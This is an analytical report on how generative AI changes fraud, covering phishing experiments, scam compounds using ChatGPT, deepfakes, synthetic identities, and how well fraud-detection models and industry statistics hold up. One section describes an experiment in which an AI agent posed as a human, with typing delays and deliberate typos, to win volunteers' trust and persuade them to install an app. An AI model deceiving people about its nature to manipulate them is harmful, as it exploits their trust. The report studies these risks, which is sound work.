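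The two studies also used different models. Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware, and the university warned its staff a week before the phishing exercise. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading commercial models in 2024. Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so both studies are more likely to understate than overstate what AI can now do. AI phishing also seems to have improved since an earlier experiment by Heiding with 112 people, which Czybik and colleagues cite. In that experiment, GPT-4's emails drew clicks from up to 44% and human-crafted ones from up to 79%.

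*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) measures how many people clicked on a link in a phishing email and how many entered data on the page behind it, which matters because a click alone does not cost anyone money. The emails imitated messages from within a large educational organisation, as if a criminal had taken over a colleague's account. AI-written and human-written emails had similar rates of opening, clicking and data entry.

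Two other studies from 2026 measured what people thought of AI-written emails, not whether they clicked. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) showed 180 American workers emails that GPT-4o had written about their own workplaces, and told them in advance that the emails were simulated phishing. When GPT-4o had only the employer's name, the emails scored 57 out of 100 for convincingness, and participants chose "open the link" for 32% of them. When it also had the person's name, job title, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project, the score rose to 64 and the share to 43%. Incorrect details raised suspicion, as when a participant who did not write lesson plans received an email about them.

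The other study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), compared real phishing emails with ones an AI wrote using people's public Instagram posts. Its 70 participants rated either the AI emails or the real ones for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. The AI emails averaged 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. Participants also found the AI emails slightly less suspicious than harmless business emails. But the real phishing emails came from a database of reported attacks, which may leave out the most convincing ones because nobody recognised them. The participants were also judging messages addressed to strangers, so they could not tell whether the personal details were true.

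These ratings help explain why an email works, but they are a poor guide to how often it will work. Survey participants risk nothing by choosing "open the link", and they may read the email more closely than they would when busy.

### Why a lower cost means more targets

A simple model shows why criminals might want AI even when a skilled human writes better emails. Suppose a criminal targets *N* people at a cost of *c* each. A share *r* of them lose money, and the average victim loses *L*. The expected profit is

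*N*(*rL* − *c*).

Targeting someone is profitable only if the chance that they respond (*r*) multiplied by the amount they would lose (*L*) is greater than the cost of targeting them (*c*). Lowering that cost therefore makes it profitable to target people who have less money or are less likely to respond.

The numbers in the table below are illustrative. The click rates are rounded from Czybik and colleagues' results for people who had public information available about them. The researchers spent seven minutes personalising each email by hand, which costs $2.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour. They put the cost of an AI-personalised email at $0.03. The table also assumes that a generic email costs a tenth of a cent and that one in 100 people who click loses money.

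| Method | Cost per target | Share who lose money | Break-even loss | Profit per 1,000 targets if *L* = $50 | If *L* = $500 | If *L* = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic email | $0.001 | 0.06% | $1.67 | $29 | $299 | $2,999 |
| AI-personalised email | $0.03 | 0.10% | $30 | $20 | $470 | $4,970 |
| Hand-personalised email | $2.33 | 0.24% | $971 | −$2,210 | −$1,130 | $9,670 |

On these assumptions, AI personalisation is the most profitable method per target when the potential loss is between about $70 and $1,640. Generic emails are more profitable below that range, and emails written by a person are more profitable above it. For example, a target who could lose $500 is well worth the three cents that AI personalisation costs, but not seven minutes of a human writer's time.

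Even with rich targets, one person could write only about 340 emails in a 40-hour week, for a profit of roughly $3,300 if each victim loses $5,000. Software that wrote to 10,000 such people would make $49,700. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) similarly argued that once AI makes personalisation cheap, an attacker who would have sent generic emails has a reason to switch to spear phishing, and a stronger incentive to attack at all. In a summary of the 101-person experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, Kao puts the saving over manual attacks at up to 50 times.

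The weakest assumption in the table is that one in 100 people who click will lose money. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the break-even loss for an AI-personalised email rises from $30 to $300. None of the phishing experiments measured this rate, which depends on whether the victim enters a password, a second security check stops the login and the bank blocks the payment. The criminal also needs an account to receive the money, which AI-written emails don't provide.

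Spam filters might also block criminals' emails. The university set its filter to accept email from the researchers' server, which criminals could not count on. When the filter did check 3,949 of the emails, it flagged only one, but the researchers note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names. The response rate could also fall as people who receive many personalised frauds learn to distrust personal details.

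### Scams that depend on long conversations

Some scams take weeks of conversation, so labour is a large part of their cost. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them forced to work there by traffickers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by text message.

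In these interviews, all 34 insiders who were asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Scammers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies based on the chat so far. The researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, so the 34 are not a random sample of the industry, but their agreement suggests that the practice is common.

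None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for AI by the message. AI had not yet lowered *c* enough to replace these workers. But it did let them write to victims in more languages, and some operations were testing whether one worker could use it to handle several victims at once. Managers left the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, to their most skilled people. Falling AI prices would weaken the main obstacle, and police raids on the compounds would give the gangs another reason to automate.

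Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing that both were human. One was an AI agent that added typing delays and small spelling mistakes. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

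With so few volunteers, those percentages represent about ten and four people. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. The requests also differed, because the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and experienced scammers might have done better.

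Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing one's savings, and the researchers had asked the volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. A real scammer has to keep the attention of someone who can stop replying at any time. The experiment makes it plausible that an AI can win a stranger's trust over a week, but it doesn't show how many people would lose money to an AI scammer.

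### First-party fraud

Many first-party frauds need no technology. A customer can falsely report a missing parcel in one sentence. AI helps when the business asks for proof, because the customer can use it to generate a photograph of a broken vase or a receipt for something they never bought. AI could also draw in people who were willing to cheat but didn't know how.

That last possibility is Socure's claim, as Singal reported in October 2026. The evidence is that offenders target more businesses and use genuine identities, but this does not show that new people are committing fraud. Existing offenders could be targeting more businesses, and first-party fraud involves a genuine identity by definition.

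Socure sells identity verification, so it has a commercial interest in this type of fraud. Socure's *First-Party Fraud Consortium* describes a network launched in 2023 in which banks, fintechs, gaming companies and others share data to find repeat offenders. If Socure's new finding came from this network, the number of businesses per offender would tend to rise whenever more companies joined, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

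Socure's earlier *Holiday First-Party Fraud Trends*, based on an online survey of 2,000 American shoppers in December 2024, points to a different motive. Of those who admitted to first-party fraud, 90% blamed financial struggles such as inflation and credit card interest, according to Biometric Update's *40m Americans committed first party fraud over the holiday season*. But people may give hardship as an excuse, since 25% of those with household incomes above $100,000 admitted to such fraud, compared with 11% of those with lower incomes. AI could still have made the fraud easier for people who already had a motive.

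First-party fraud was already common before Socure made its claim. In 2024 it made up 36% of reported fraud worldwide, more than any other type, according to figures from the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions cited in Biometric Update's *Spike in first party fraud could presage raging storm of generative AI*. For 2025, the company named cost-of-living pressures among the causes of rising fraud, according to the financial news site FF News.

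Even counts of first-party fraud are uncertain. An interviewee in The FR's *Inside Alloy's 2026 State of Fraud report*, which covers research by the fraud prevention company Alloy, says that AI makes it harder to tell a dishonest customer from a criminal posing as a customer. If businesses mistake more impostors for customers, recorded first-party fraud will rise even if customers are as honest as before. To support its claim, Socure would need to find people with no history of fraud who used AI the first time they committed it, and show that they would not have committed it without AI.

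### Forged documents

Forgers used to need some skill with image-editing software, and their edits often left traces such as mismatched fonts or a blurred patch around an altered number. Generative AI can create the whole image without those traces and vary it for every application. This makes each forgery cheaper and reduces the skill required.

Fintechs named document forgery as a risk most often (65%) and retailers with both shops and websites least often (40%). The groups are small, but the order makes sense because fintechs usually open accounts online and rely on images that customers upload. Biometric Update's *Generative AI has ushered in a new era of fraud* reports a claim by the bank-data company Plaid that generative AI has made it easier to falsify documents. Plaid sells identity checks, and its claim doesn't show how often forgeries succeed.

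Businesses cannot easily measure this themselves, because they can count only the forgeries they discover. AI can make a payslip look perfect, but it can't add the applicant to the employer's payroll, so a lender that confirms the salary with the employer doesn't have to rely on how the payslip looks.

### Bots

Criminals used bots long before generative AI. A bot can try thousands of stolen passwords on a shop's login page or test which stolen card numbers still work. In the model, *c* was already close to zero for these attacks. AI can raise *r*, the share of attacks that succeed, by helping bots get past systems that look for mechanical behaviour. For example, a more capable bot can vary its timing instead of filling in every form at the same speed, and can adapt to a change in page layout that may stop a simple bot from working.

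The AI agent in the romance-baiting experiment is an example of this kind of imitation. Its developers had to slow it down and give it spelling mistakes because instant, flawless replies would have revealed that it was an AI. The agent only had to convince people, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether similar tricks would deceive a shop's security software.

Bots worry 60% of consumer technology and electronics companies but only 23% of retail banks. With about 30 companies in each group, chance alone would not normally produce a gap this large. One possible reason is that electronics are easy to resell, so criminals have more to gain from automated purchases with stolen cards.

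### Cloned voices and false faces

Voice-cloning software uses recordings of a person to generate new speech in their voice. A criminal might call a father in his daughter's cloned voice and ask for money, or call an accounts department posing as the chief executive. Both frauds existed before AI, but they relied on the victim not noticing that the voice was wrong. Cloning removes that warning sign, so a larger share of victims should respond.

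It's difficult to measure how much voice cloning helps criminals. In a listening test, people can compare recordings calmly and know that some may be fake. A father who hears his daughter crying on a poor phone line has no reason to think about voice cloning and may be too frightened to listen critically. A test could therefore overstate how well people detect clones in real life. It could also miss the ways they protect themselves, such as hanging up and calling the daughter's own number.

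The romance-baiting interviews provide evidence that criminals use AI to fake faces. After a scammer has built up trust through text, victims often ask for a video call to confirm that the person is real. The scammer gets past this sensible precaution by making a short call in which software replaces the scammer's face with the one in the profile photographs. Gressel and colleagues classed this kind of synthetic media as "routine", meaning that at least 75% of the 34 insiders reported it.

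The other main use is to deceive a company's identity check. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) describes criminals using AI-altered documents, faces, voices or videos to impersonate someone. Consumer technology companies named deepfake video or images most often, at 57%, compared with 20% of retailers with both shops and websites. The survey doesn't distinguish between companies that had caught such an attempt and those that only feared one.

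### Synthetic identities

Criminals can use AI to invent many borrowers, each with their own name, address, email account and phone number that fit together. Making up these details by hand is tedious, so criminals used to reuse them. When twenty loan applicants share a phone number, a lender can connect them and discover the whole group. With AI, criminals can generate separate details for each applicant, so the lender no longer has that connection to find.

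Socure's *Fraudsters are Changing the Playbook* (2026) reports that fraudulent applications share contact details less often than before, with a faster decline from early 2025. Socure projects that almost every fraudulent identity will have its own email address by 2027. The report also describes criminals creating an identity and using it in an attack within 48 hours. Socure attributes the change to AI. The timing fits, but ordinary software could already create unique email addresses in bulk, and criminals had a reason to stop reusing contact details once companies began checking for reuse.

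Synthetic identities come last in Experian's ranking, yet LexisNexis found that they were the fastest-growing type of fraud. They increased eightfold in 2025 and reached 11% of reported cases worldwide, according to SC Media's *Synthetic ID fraud surges 8x as AI fuels deception*. Some of that increase could come from better detection or a change in how companies classify cases. Many companies may also underestimate the problem, because an invented person can't report identity theft. A lender that sees only an unpaid loan may record it as an ordinary bad debt.

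## How do businesses use AI against fraud, and does it work?

Experian said in its press release headline that 80% of businesses use AI to combat threats. The full report describes them as companies that use machine learning or generative AI to manage fraud. But the survey answers behind the figure, which appear in the webinar slides, don't fit that description.

| What the company uses in managing fraud | Share of businesses |
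|---|---|
| Machine learning, plus experiments with generative AI | 42% |
| Generative AI in production, for detecting fraud | 38% |
| Traditional machine learning only | 13% |
| No AI | 6% |

The 80% is the sum of the first two rows, which cover companies that use generative AI or are trying it out. Adding the companies that rely on machine learning alone brings the total to about 93%, so Experian understates how many businesses have adopted some kind of AI. It also overstates how established generative AI is, because more than half of the 80% are only experimenting with it.

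### Did use double in a year?

A year earlier, Experian (2025) announced that "over a third" of companies were using AI, including generative AI, to fight fraud. A reader comparing the two press releases would conclude that use had more than doubled.

The earlier figure, 37%, comes from a list of fraud prevention tools that companies said they used. On a similar list in the 2026 survey, generative AI fell to 27%. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, also fell, from 47% to 31%, and physical biometrics such as fingerprints and face scans fell from 33% to 22%. Companies are unlikely to have abandoned these tools on that scale within a year. HarrisX more likely changed the question, for example by offering more options or limiting how many a company could choose.

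The 80% comes from a different question, which also counted experiments. The closest match to the 37% is the 38% with generative AI in production, which would suggest no growth.

Another survey found far less use of AI. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveyed its members in October 2025 with SAS, which sells analytics software. According to ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), 25% of organisations used AI or machine learning to analyse data for fraud, up from 18% in 2024, and 16% used generative AI. These figures are rough because fewer than 1% of the members who received the survey gave a usable answer. The two surveys also cover different organisations. A quarter of ACFE's respondents worked for governments, regulators or the police, and many look for fraud by employees and suppliers. Experian surveyed only businesses,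 many of them in industries that face heavy online fraud.

Experian also breaks its results down by sector.

| Sector | Machine learning plus generative AI experiments | Generative AI in production | Machine learning only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail banks | 40% | 33% | 20% | 7% |
| Fintechs | 62% | 32% | 5% | 0% |
| Digital-only retailers | 33% | 43% | 10% | 10% |
| Retailers with shops and websites | 43% | 33% | 10% | 10% |
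| Consumer technology and electronics | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Telecoms providers | 42% | 37% | 19% | 2% |
| Car industry | 48% | 37% | 11% | 4% |

Most sectors have only about 30 companies, so few of these differences mean much. Digital-only retailers lead in production use, but only with 13 companies compared with 10 retail banks. Use of some form of AI is high in every sector.

"Using generative AI" can also mean several things. Among the organisations in ACFE's survey that used generative AI against fraud, 49% used it to detect phishing and scams, and 45% used it to write reports. A company could count as a user even if its investigators only use a chatbot to write up cases that other software caught.

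### How a payment gets its score

The software that approves or blocks payments usually uses machine learning. Suppose a bank customer asks to send $5,000 to an account she has never paid before.

1. The bank's software collects signals, such as which device she is using, where she is, how much she normally sends and whether she changed her password recently.
2. A model trained on past payments, which the bank has labelled as fraudulent or genuine, turns these signals into a score. It might estimate a 2% chance of fraud.
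3. The bank's rules turn the score into an action. A low score lets the payment through, a middling one triggers a request for more proof, and a high one blocks the payment or sends it to an employee.
4. The bank later learns whether the payment was genuine and uses the result to train the next version of the model.

The right point at which to ask for proof depends on the amount at stake. Let *p* be the estimated chance of fraud, *L* the loss if a fraudulent payment goes through, and *C* the cost of troubling a genuine customer, including staff time and lost business. If the check stops every criminal, it is worthwhile when

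*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If *C* is $5, the bank should check a $50 payment only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 9%, but a $5,000 payment when it exceeds 0.1%. The bank would therefore check the $5,000 payment from the customer with a 2% score, but not a $50 one.

Experian recommends the same approach, which it calls adaptive authentication. It suggests stronger checks when someone opens or recovers an account or makes a high-value transaction, and fewer checks when a customer logs in from a familiar device.

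Identity checks work better against unauthorised fraud than against scams. A face scan may stop a thief who has stolen a password, but it won't stop a customer whom a criminal has persuaded to move her savings, because she is the account holder. To stop that payment, the bank has to recognise that the payment itself is suspicious, then delay it or convince her that she is being deceived.

Generative AI is more useful for material that doesn't fit into a table of numbers. It can read an uploaded payslip and compare it with the rest of an application, or summarise a long case file for an investigator.

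### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million transactions are fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of the fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine transactions. It will flag 950 fraudulent transactions and 9,990 genuine ones, so only 8.7% of the transactions it flags will be fraudulent.

In general, if a share *b* of transactions are fraudulent, and the detector catches a share *d* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of alarms that are correct is

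*db*/(*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

| Fraud caught | Genuine transactions flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 99% | 1% | 10,980 | 9.0% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 5,945 | 16.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 48.7% |

Cutting false alarms changes the last column far more than catching more fraud, which barely affects it. A vendor that advertises only its detection rate therefore leaves out the false alarm rate, the number that matters most to genuine customers.

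The 95% in this example is a high estimate. When Experian launched a fraud score for British businesses in 2022, it claimed that the riskiest 1% of transactions contained two-thirds of all frauds. Flagging that 1% of the same million transactions would raise 10,000 alarms, of which about 667, or 6.7%, would be fraud.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, also has this problem. It uses 76 filters to check tax returns for signs of identity theft, usually a criminal claiming a refund with someone else's Social Security number. TIGTA's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, doesn't describe the filters as AI, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. In 2024 the filters selected 4.4 million returns, of which about 2.4 million were legitimate. Those legitimate returns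 were 1.4% of all returns filed, close to the false alarm rate in the example.

By late December the IRS had confirmed identity theft in 185,000 of the selected returns, or about 4%. Many of the rest were still unresolved, partly because people don't always answer IRS requests to prove their identity. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of IRS Refunds Stuck in Backlog Over ID Theft Concerns* (2025) reports that about 1.5 million such requests were unanswered at the end of the 2025 filing season. Criminals have good reason to ignore these letters, but genuine taxpayers may also fail to reply because they have moved or think the letter is a scam.

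According to the audit, the IRS extended some of its filters in 2024 to a group of returns they had previously skipped. The number of returns selected for checks in that group rose from 78,000 to 263,000. Suspicious returns roughly doubled, from about 61,000 to 132,000, while legitimate returns rose almost eightfold, from about 17,000 to 132,000, increasing their share of selections from 22% to 50%.

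That may still have been a worthwhile tradeoff. Taxpayers who prove their identity have their returns processed within 13 days on average, while victims of successful identity theft wait about 18 months for the IRS to resolve their cases.

### Evidence that the defences work

The best test would compare cases a model picked with cases picked at random. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does this with a machine learning model for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants can request an advance while they wait for their first payment, and the model scores each request before DWP pays. High-risk requests go to an employee, along with a random control group. The employee doesn't see the score and isn't told that the model made the referral, which should stop the model influencing the decision.

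According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection in the year to March 2025. This is good evidence that it works better than chance, but most of its referrals could still come from honest people. If 2% of random requests were fraudulent, only about 6% of the model's referrals would be. The delay for honest people is short, with a median of one day.

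The savings have been modest. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve this type of fraud, but estimates that fraud and error on advances could still reach £60 million a year. Unless the model has also deterred many criminals, other controls probably account for most of the improvement.

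Employees who review existing Universal Credit claims have saved far more than the model. Civil Service World's *Fraud and error* puts the estimated savings at £581 million by March 2025, from 1.15 million reviews done by about 6,000 people. The two programmes aren't direct competitors, since the reviews cover whole claims and the model covers only advances, which totalled £0.8 billion in 2024–25. Still, the comparison shows that AI isn't always the larger part of a fraud defence.

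The US Treasury reports larger sums from using machine learning against check fraud. It reported recovering $375 million in fiscal 2023, the first year (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*). Government Executive (2024) reported that the department put recoveries at $1 billion for fiscal 2024. Miskell (2026), in *Statement of Renata Miskell*, told Congress that the Treasury had prevented and recovered over $1.9 billion in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. If the department counted the same way each time, the 2025 figure was about $0.9 billion, so growth had stopped.

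Money recovered from a bank is more tangible than estimates of prevented losses, but the Treasury had no control group. It introduced the system after check fraud had risen by 385% nationwide since the pandemic, so any system would have had more to recover. The AI process also sped up the Treasury's requests to banks, which may explain some of the benefit.

These cases suggest that machine learning can find fraud better than random checks and can help an agency get money back. But they come from governments, which face different fraud from a shop or a bank, and none tests generative AI.

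### What "fraud prevented" means

Companies that sell fraud tools usually publish the total losses they say the tools helped avoid, rather than tests of how well the tools work. Experian, for example, says its tools helped clients avoid $19 billion in losses in 2025. It gave the same figure for 2024 in the previous year's release. The match may be a coincidence, or Experian may have reused an old estimate. Experian doesn't explain its method in either release.

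The method can greatly change such a total. Suppose each of the million transactions in the example is worth $100. The detector stops $95,000 of fraud but flags transactions worth $1,094,000. A vendor that counted everything flagged as "fraud prevented" would overstate its success by a factor of more than 11. A criminal who tries the same stolen card five times could also add five prevented losses to the total, although the card might have worked only once. And the client's bank would have blocked some of the fraud without the vendor's product.

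There is no evidence that Experian counts in any of these ways. But without knowing how Experian calculated the $19 billion, readers can't tell how much fraud its tools stopped.

Companies' opinions of their own tools are no more helpful. In Experian's survey, between 84% and 93% of the companies using each of the 13 measures charted, from security questions to adaptive authentication, were confident in it. Experian pointed out in 2025 that security questions are an old and fallible method, yet 88% of the companies using them were confident in them. When every measure scores this highly, the ratings can't show which ones work. ACFE's respondents were much less confident, with only 7% rating their organisation as more than moderately prepared for AI-powered fraud.

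### What the checks cost customers

A false positive can lead a business to refuse a genuine payment, known as a false decline, and lose the sale and perhaps the customer. In ACFE's survey, roughly two-thirds of respondents called excessive false positives a major or moderate challenge when introducing new anti-fraud technology.

Asking a flagged customer for proof usually costs a business less than refusing the order. Suppose a shop earns $10 on each genuine $100 order and loses $100 on each fraudulent one. If it declined all 10,940 flagged orders in the earlier example, it would avoid $95,000 in fraud but lose $99,900 in profit, so it would be better off with no detector. If it asked those customers for proof and 15% of the genuine ones left, it would lose about $15,000 in profit. It would still avoid the full $95,000 in fraud as long as no criminal passed the check.

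In Experian's survey, 15% of consumers said they would abandon online shopping within 30 seconds of delay, and another 34% would leave within a minute. Consumers were less patient with banks, where 25% would give up trying to access their account within 30 seconds and another 32% within a minute.

Yet 84% say they are willing to complete extra security steps if it helps prevent fraud. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because people have a good reason to accept the delay in the second question but no reason to accept a slow login page. Both results also measure intentions rather than behavior. Someone who abandons a bank's app after 30 seconds probably still needs to pay the rent and will try again, whereas a frustrated shopper can buy from another website.

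In Experian's 2025 survey, four in ten consumers said they had considered giving up while opening a new account because of a bad experience. About half of those, or roughly one in five consumers overall, went to a competitor. "A bad experience" could include a confusing form as well as a security check.

Experian also reports a gap between the measures people trust and the ones businesses use. Behavioural biometrics, which recognise people by habits such as how they type or hold a phone, make 83% of consumers feel secure, followed by approval through a banking app (76%) and physical biometrics (75%). Businesses most often use security questions (32%), multi-factor authentication (31%), and passwords and checks on a second device (30% each), while physical biometrics rank tenth.

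The gap is partly due to different labels for overlapping methods. A PIN sent to a mobile phone, which makes 72% of consumers feel secure, is a common form of both multi-factor authentication and second-device checks. How secure people feel also doesn't show how well a method works. Most people have never seen behavioural biometrics at work and can't judge how often they fail. A business could still reasonably prefer them to security questions, because they run in the background without any effort from the customer.

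### Who checks the models

Fraud models need regular checks because criminals change their methods and customers change their habits. Nearly half of the businesses in Experian's survey have a formal, documented system for governing and monitoring their fraud models. Another 29% do it informally, and 16% are still developing a system.

Three-quarters of ACFE's respondents considered bias an important factor in whether to adopt generative AI, but only 18% said their organisation tests its fraud models for bias or fairness. Just 6% were completely confident that they could explain how such models reach their decisions, which makes it hard to tell a customer why they were wrongly refused.

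In its assessment, DWP found that the model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, but employees were no more likely to reject them. For some age groups, referrals were more frequent and less often correct, so people in these groups faced extra checks that the results didn't justify. DWP judged the risk of unfair treatment minimal because a person makes every decision, but said it would retrain the model.

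Consumers are divided about businesses using AI to make decisions about them. On Experian's slide, 38% are comfortable with it, 35% are uncomfortable and 27% are neutral. The question's examples were loan approvals, fraud flags and risk, and people may feel differently about each. A customer might welcome AI that spots a stolen card but object to AI that rejects her mortgage application.

Experian asked those who weren't already comfortable what would help most. Of these, 18% chose an explanation of the decision, 11% the ability to appeal and 10% independent regulation. The remaining 60% or so chose either human oversight or "nothing".

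Human oversight is practical for a mortgage application, which a lender can take days to consider, but much harder for card payments. If an employee spent five minutes on each of the 10,940 alarms in the earlier example, the work would take more than 900 hours per million transactions, and most of the customers kept waiting would have done nothing wrong.

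## Is fraud rising?

Experian offers two main pieces of evidence that fraud is growing. In its survey, 19% of businesses reported significantly higher fraud losses than in previous years and another 41% reported somewhat higher losses, which add up to the 60% in its headline findings. Experian also cites the $15.9 billion in fraud losses that American consumers reported to the FTC in 2025.

The survey result is the weaker of the two. Experian's 2025 edition had already found higher losses at nearly 60% of companies, so the share has hardly changed. A growing company can also lose more money to fraud while getting better at stopping it. If a shop's sales rise by 10% and fraud falls from 1% of sales to 0.95%, the shop loses 4.5% more money to fraud.

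Other measures of US fraud fell in 2025, some steeply. The most likely explanation is that scams took more money than in 2024, largely because more people suffered very large losses, while unauthorised fraud took about the same amount from more victims.

### Experian's growth rates

Experian gives two growth rates for the same FTC figure on losses in 2025: 32.5% in the report and 27% in the webinar.

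The higher rate, 32.5%, comes from rounding 2024 losses down to $12 billion. In testimony to Congress in March 2026, the FTC compared the $15.9 billion with losses of "over $12 billion" in 2024. Experian's own chart puts the 2024 figure at $12.5 billion, which makes the increase 27%. Apetrei (2026) used the lower rate in The Paypers' coverage, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*. In June the FTC described the increase as "about 25%", perhaps because it had revised the 2024 total or was rounding.

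Experian also claimed in the webinar that fraud grew in 2025 "at the fastest YOY rate of the last 6 years", but the chart in its report contradicts this.

| Year | Losses reported to the FTC | Growth | Increase in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.9 billion | | |
| 2020 | $3.3 billion | 74% | $1.4 billion |
| 2021 | $5.8 billion | 76% | $2.5 billion |
| 2022 | $8.8 billion | 52% | $3.0 billion |
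| 2023 | $10.0 billion | 14% | $1.2 billion |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | 25% | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | 27% | $3.4 billion |

Percentage growth in 2025 was the fastest since 2022, but about a third of the rate in 2020 and 2021. The claim would have been correct if it had referred to dollars, since the $3.4 billion increase is the largest in the series.

Most of the $15.9 billion that Experian labels "identity theft fraud losses" on the same slide did not come from identity theft. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion and imposter scams, in which a criminal poses as a bank, an agency or a relative, for another $3.5 billion. Victims of these scams usually send the money themselves.

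### What reported losses can show

The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up about 15% from 2.6 million the year before. The average loss per report rose about 10%, from roughly $4,800 to $5,300. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes the FTC's Lois Greisman, who attributed the jump partly to "a sharp increase" in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

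Fraud reports can rise even when fraud does not, because most victims never contact the FTC. The agency has estimated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. If that upper estimate is right, people reported only about 6.4% of the money they lost. If they had lost the same amount in 2025 but reported 8.1% of it, the FTC's total would have risen by 27%. Consumer watchdogs told The Spokesman-Review that people have become more willing to report their losses in recent years. The FTC also collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other agencies, companies and consumer groups, so its total can change when one of them joins or leaves.

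Reported losses have increased almost fivefold since 2020. A change in reporting could explain one year of that growth, but it is a poor explanation for all of it. For fraud to have stayed level, victims would have to be reporting almost five times as large a share of their losses as they did in 2020.

Losses reported to the FBI rose at nearly the same rate. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $20.877 billion in losses in 2025, up 26% according to Experian. IC3 accepts complaints from businesses as well as consumers, and $3 billion of the total came from business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Investment fraud was again the largest category, at $8.6 billion.

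The FTC and FBI totals may include many of the same complaints, because a victim can report a loss to both and some of the FTC's data comes from other government agencies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources would be, and adding the totals could count the same losses twice.

### The measures that fell

Two sources that don't depend on victims contacting the authorities point to a decline. *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026), from the research firm Javelin Strategy & Research, uses an annual consumer survey to estimate losses. It found that the combined cost of identity fraud and scams fell to $38 billion in 2025. Javelin counts scams separately from identity fraud, which includes crimes such as account takeover and new-account fraud. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks*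 (2026) tracks the share of attempted online transactions that its business clients suspected of being fraudulent.

| US measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FTC | $12.5 billion | $15.9 billion | +27% |
| Losses reported to IC3 | about $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Javelin's estimate for identity fraud | $27.2 billion | $27.3 billion | about 0% |
| Javelin's estimate for scams | $19.5 billion | $10.7 billion | −45% |
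| Javelin's combined estimate | $46.7 billion | $38.0 billion | −19% |
| TransUnion's rate of suspected digital fraud | about 4.6% | 3.4% | −26% |

All of the decline Javelin reports comes from scams. Within identity fraud, new-account losses grew by 13% to $7 billion, and the number of victims rose by 31% to 5.4 million. Account takeover losses fell by 4% but still exceeded $15 billion, and the number of victims rose by 18%. In both categories, the average victim lost less than in 2024.

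Companies that sell fraud prevention, including TransUnion and Mastercard, sponsored the study but had no part in the analysis. Their influence is unlikely to explain the fall in losses, since that result doesn't help them sell their products.

### Why Javelin's scam estimate fell

Sando (2026) writes in *2026 Identity Fraud Study* that Javelin refines its questions for scam victims every year. She lists "clearer scam definitions" among the reasons for the 45% decline, along with greater consumer awareness and the work of industry task forces. Clearer definitions can only change which losses the survey counts, so at least some of the decline may reflect a change in the survey rather than a drop in scam losses.

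The decline came from a 17% drop in the number of scam victims and a one-third drop in the average loss, from $868 to $579. Javelin reports 18 million victims in 2025 in its press release and about 19 million on the study's web page. Dividing total losses by the average loss gives about 18.5 million, so both are probably roundings of the same figure.

A few answers can greatly change the average loss of $579, a weakness that Florêncio and Herley criticised in earlier cybercrime surveys. Javelin surveyed 5,010 adults online in November and December 2025. The United States has about 268 million adults, so each respondent represents roughly 53,500 people. Ignoring weighting, the estimate of 18.5 million victims comes from about 345 respondents, and the $10.7 billion comes from their combined losses of only about $200,000.

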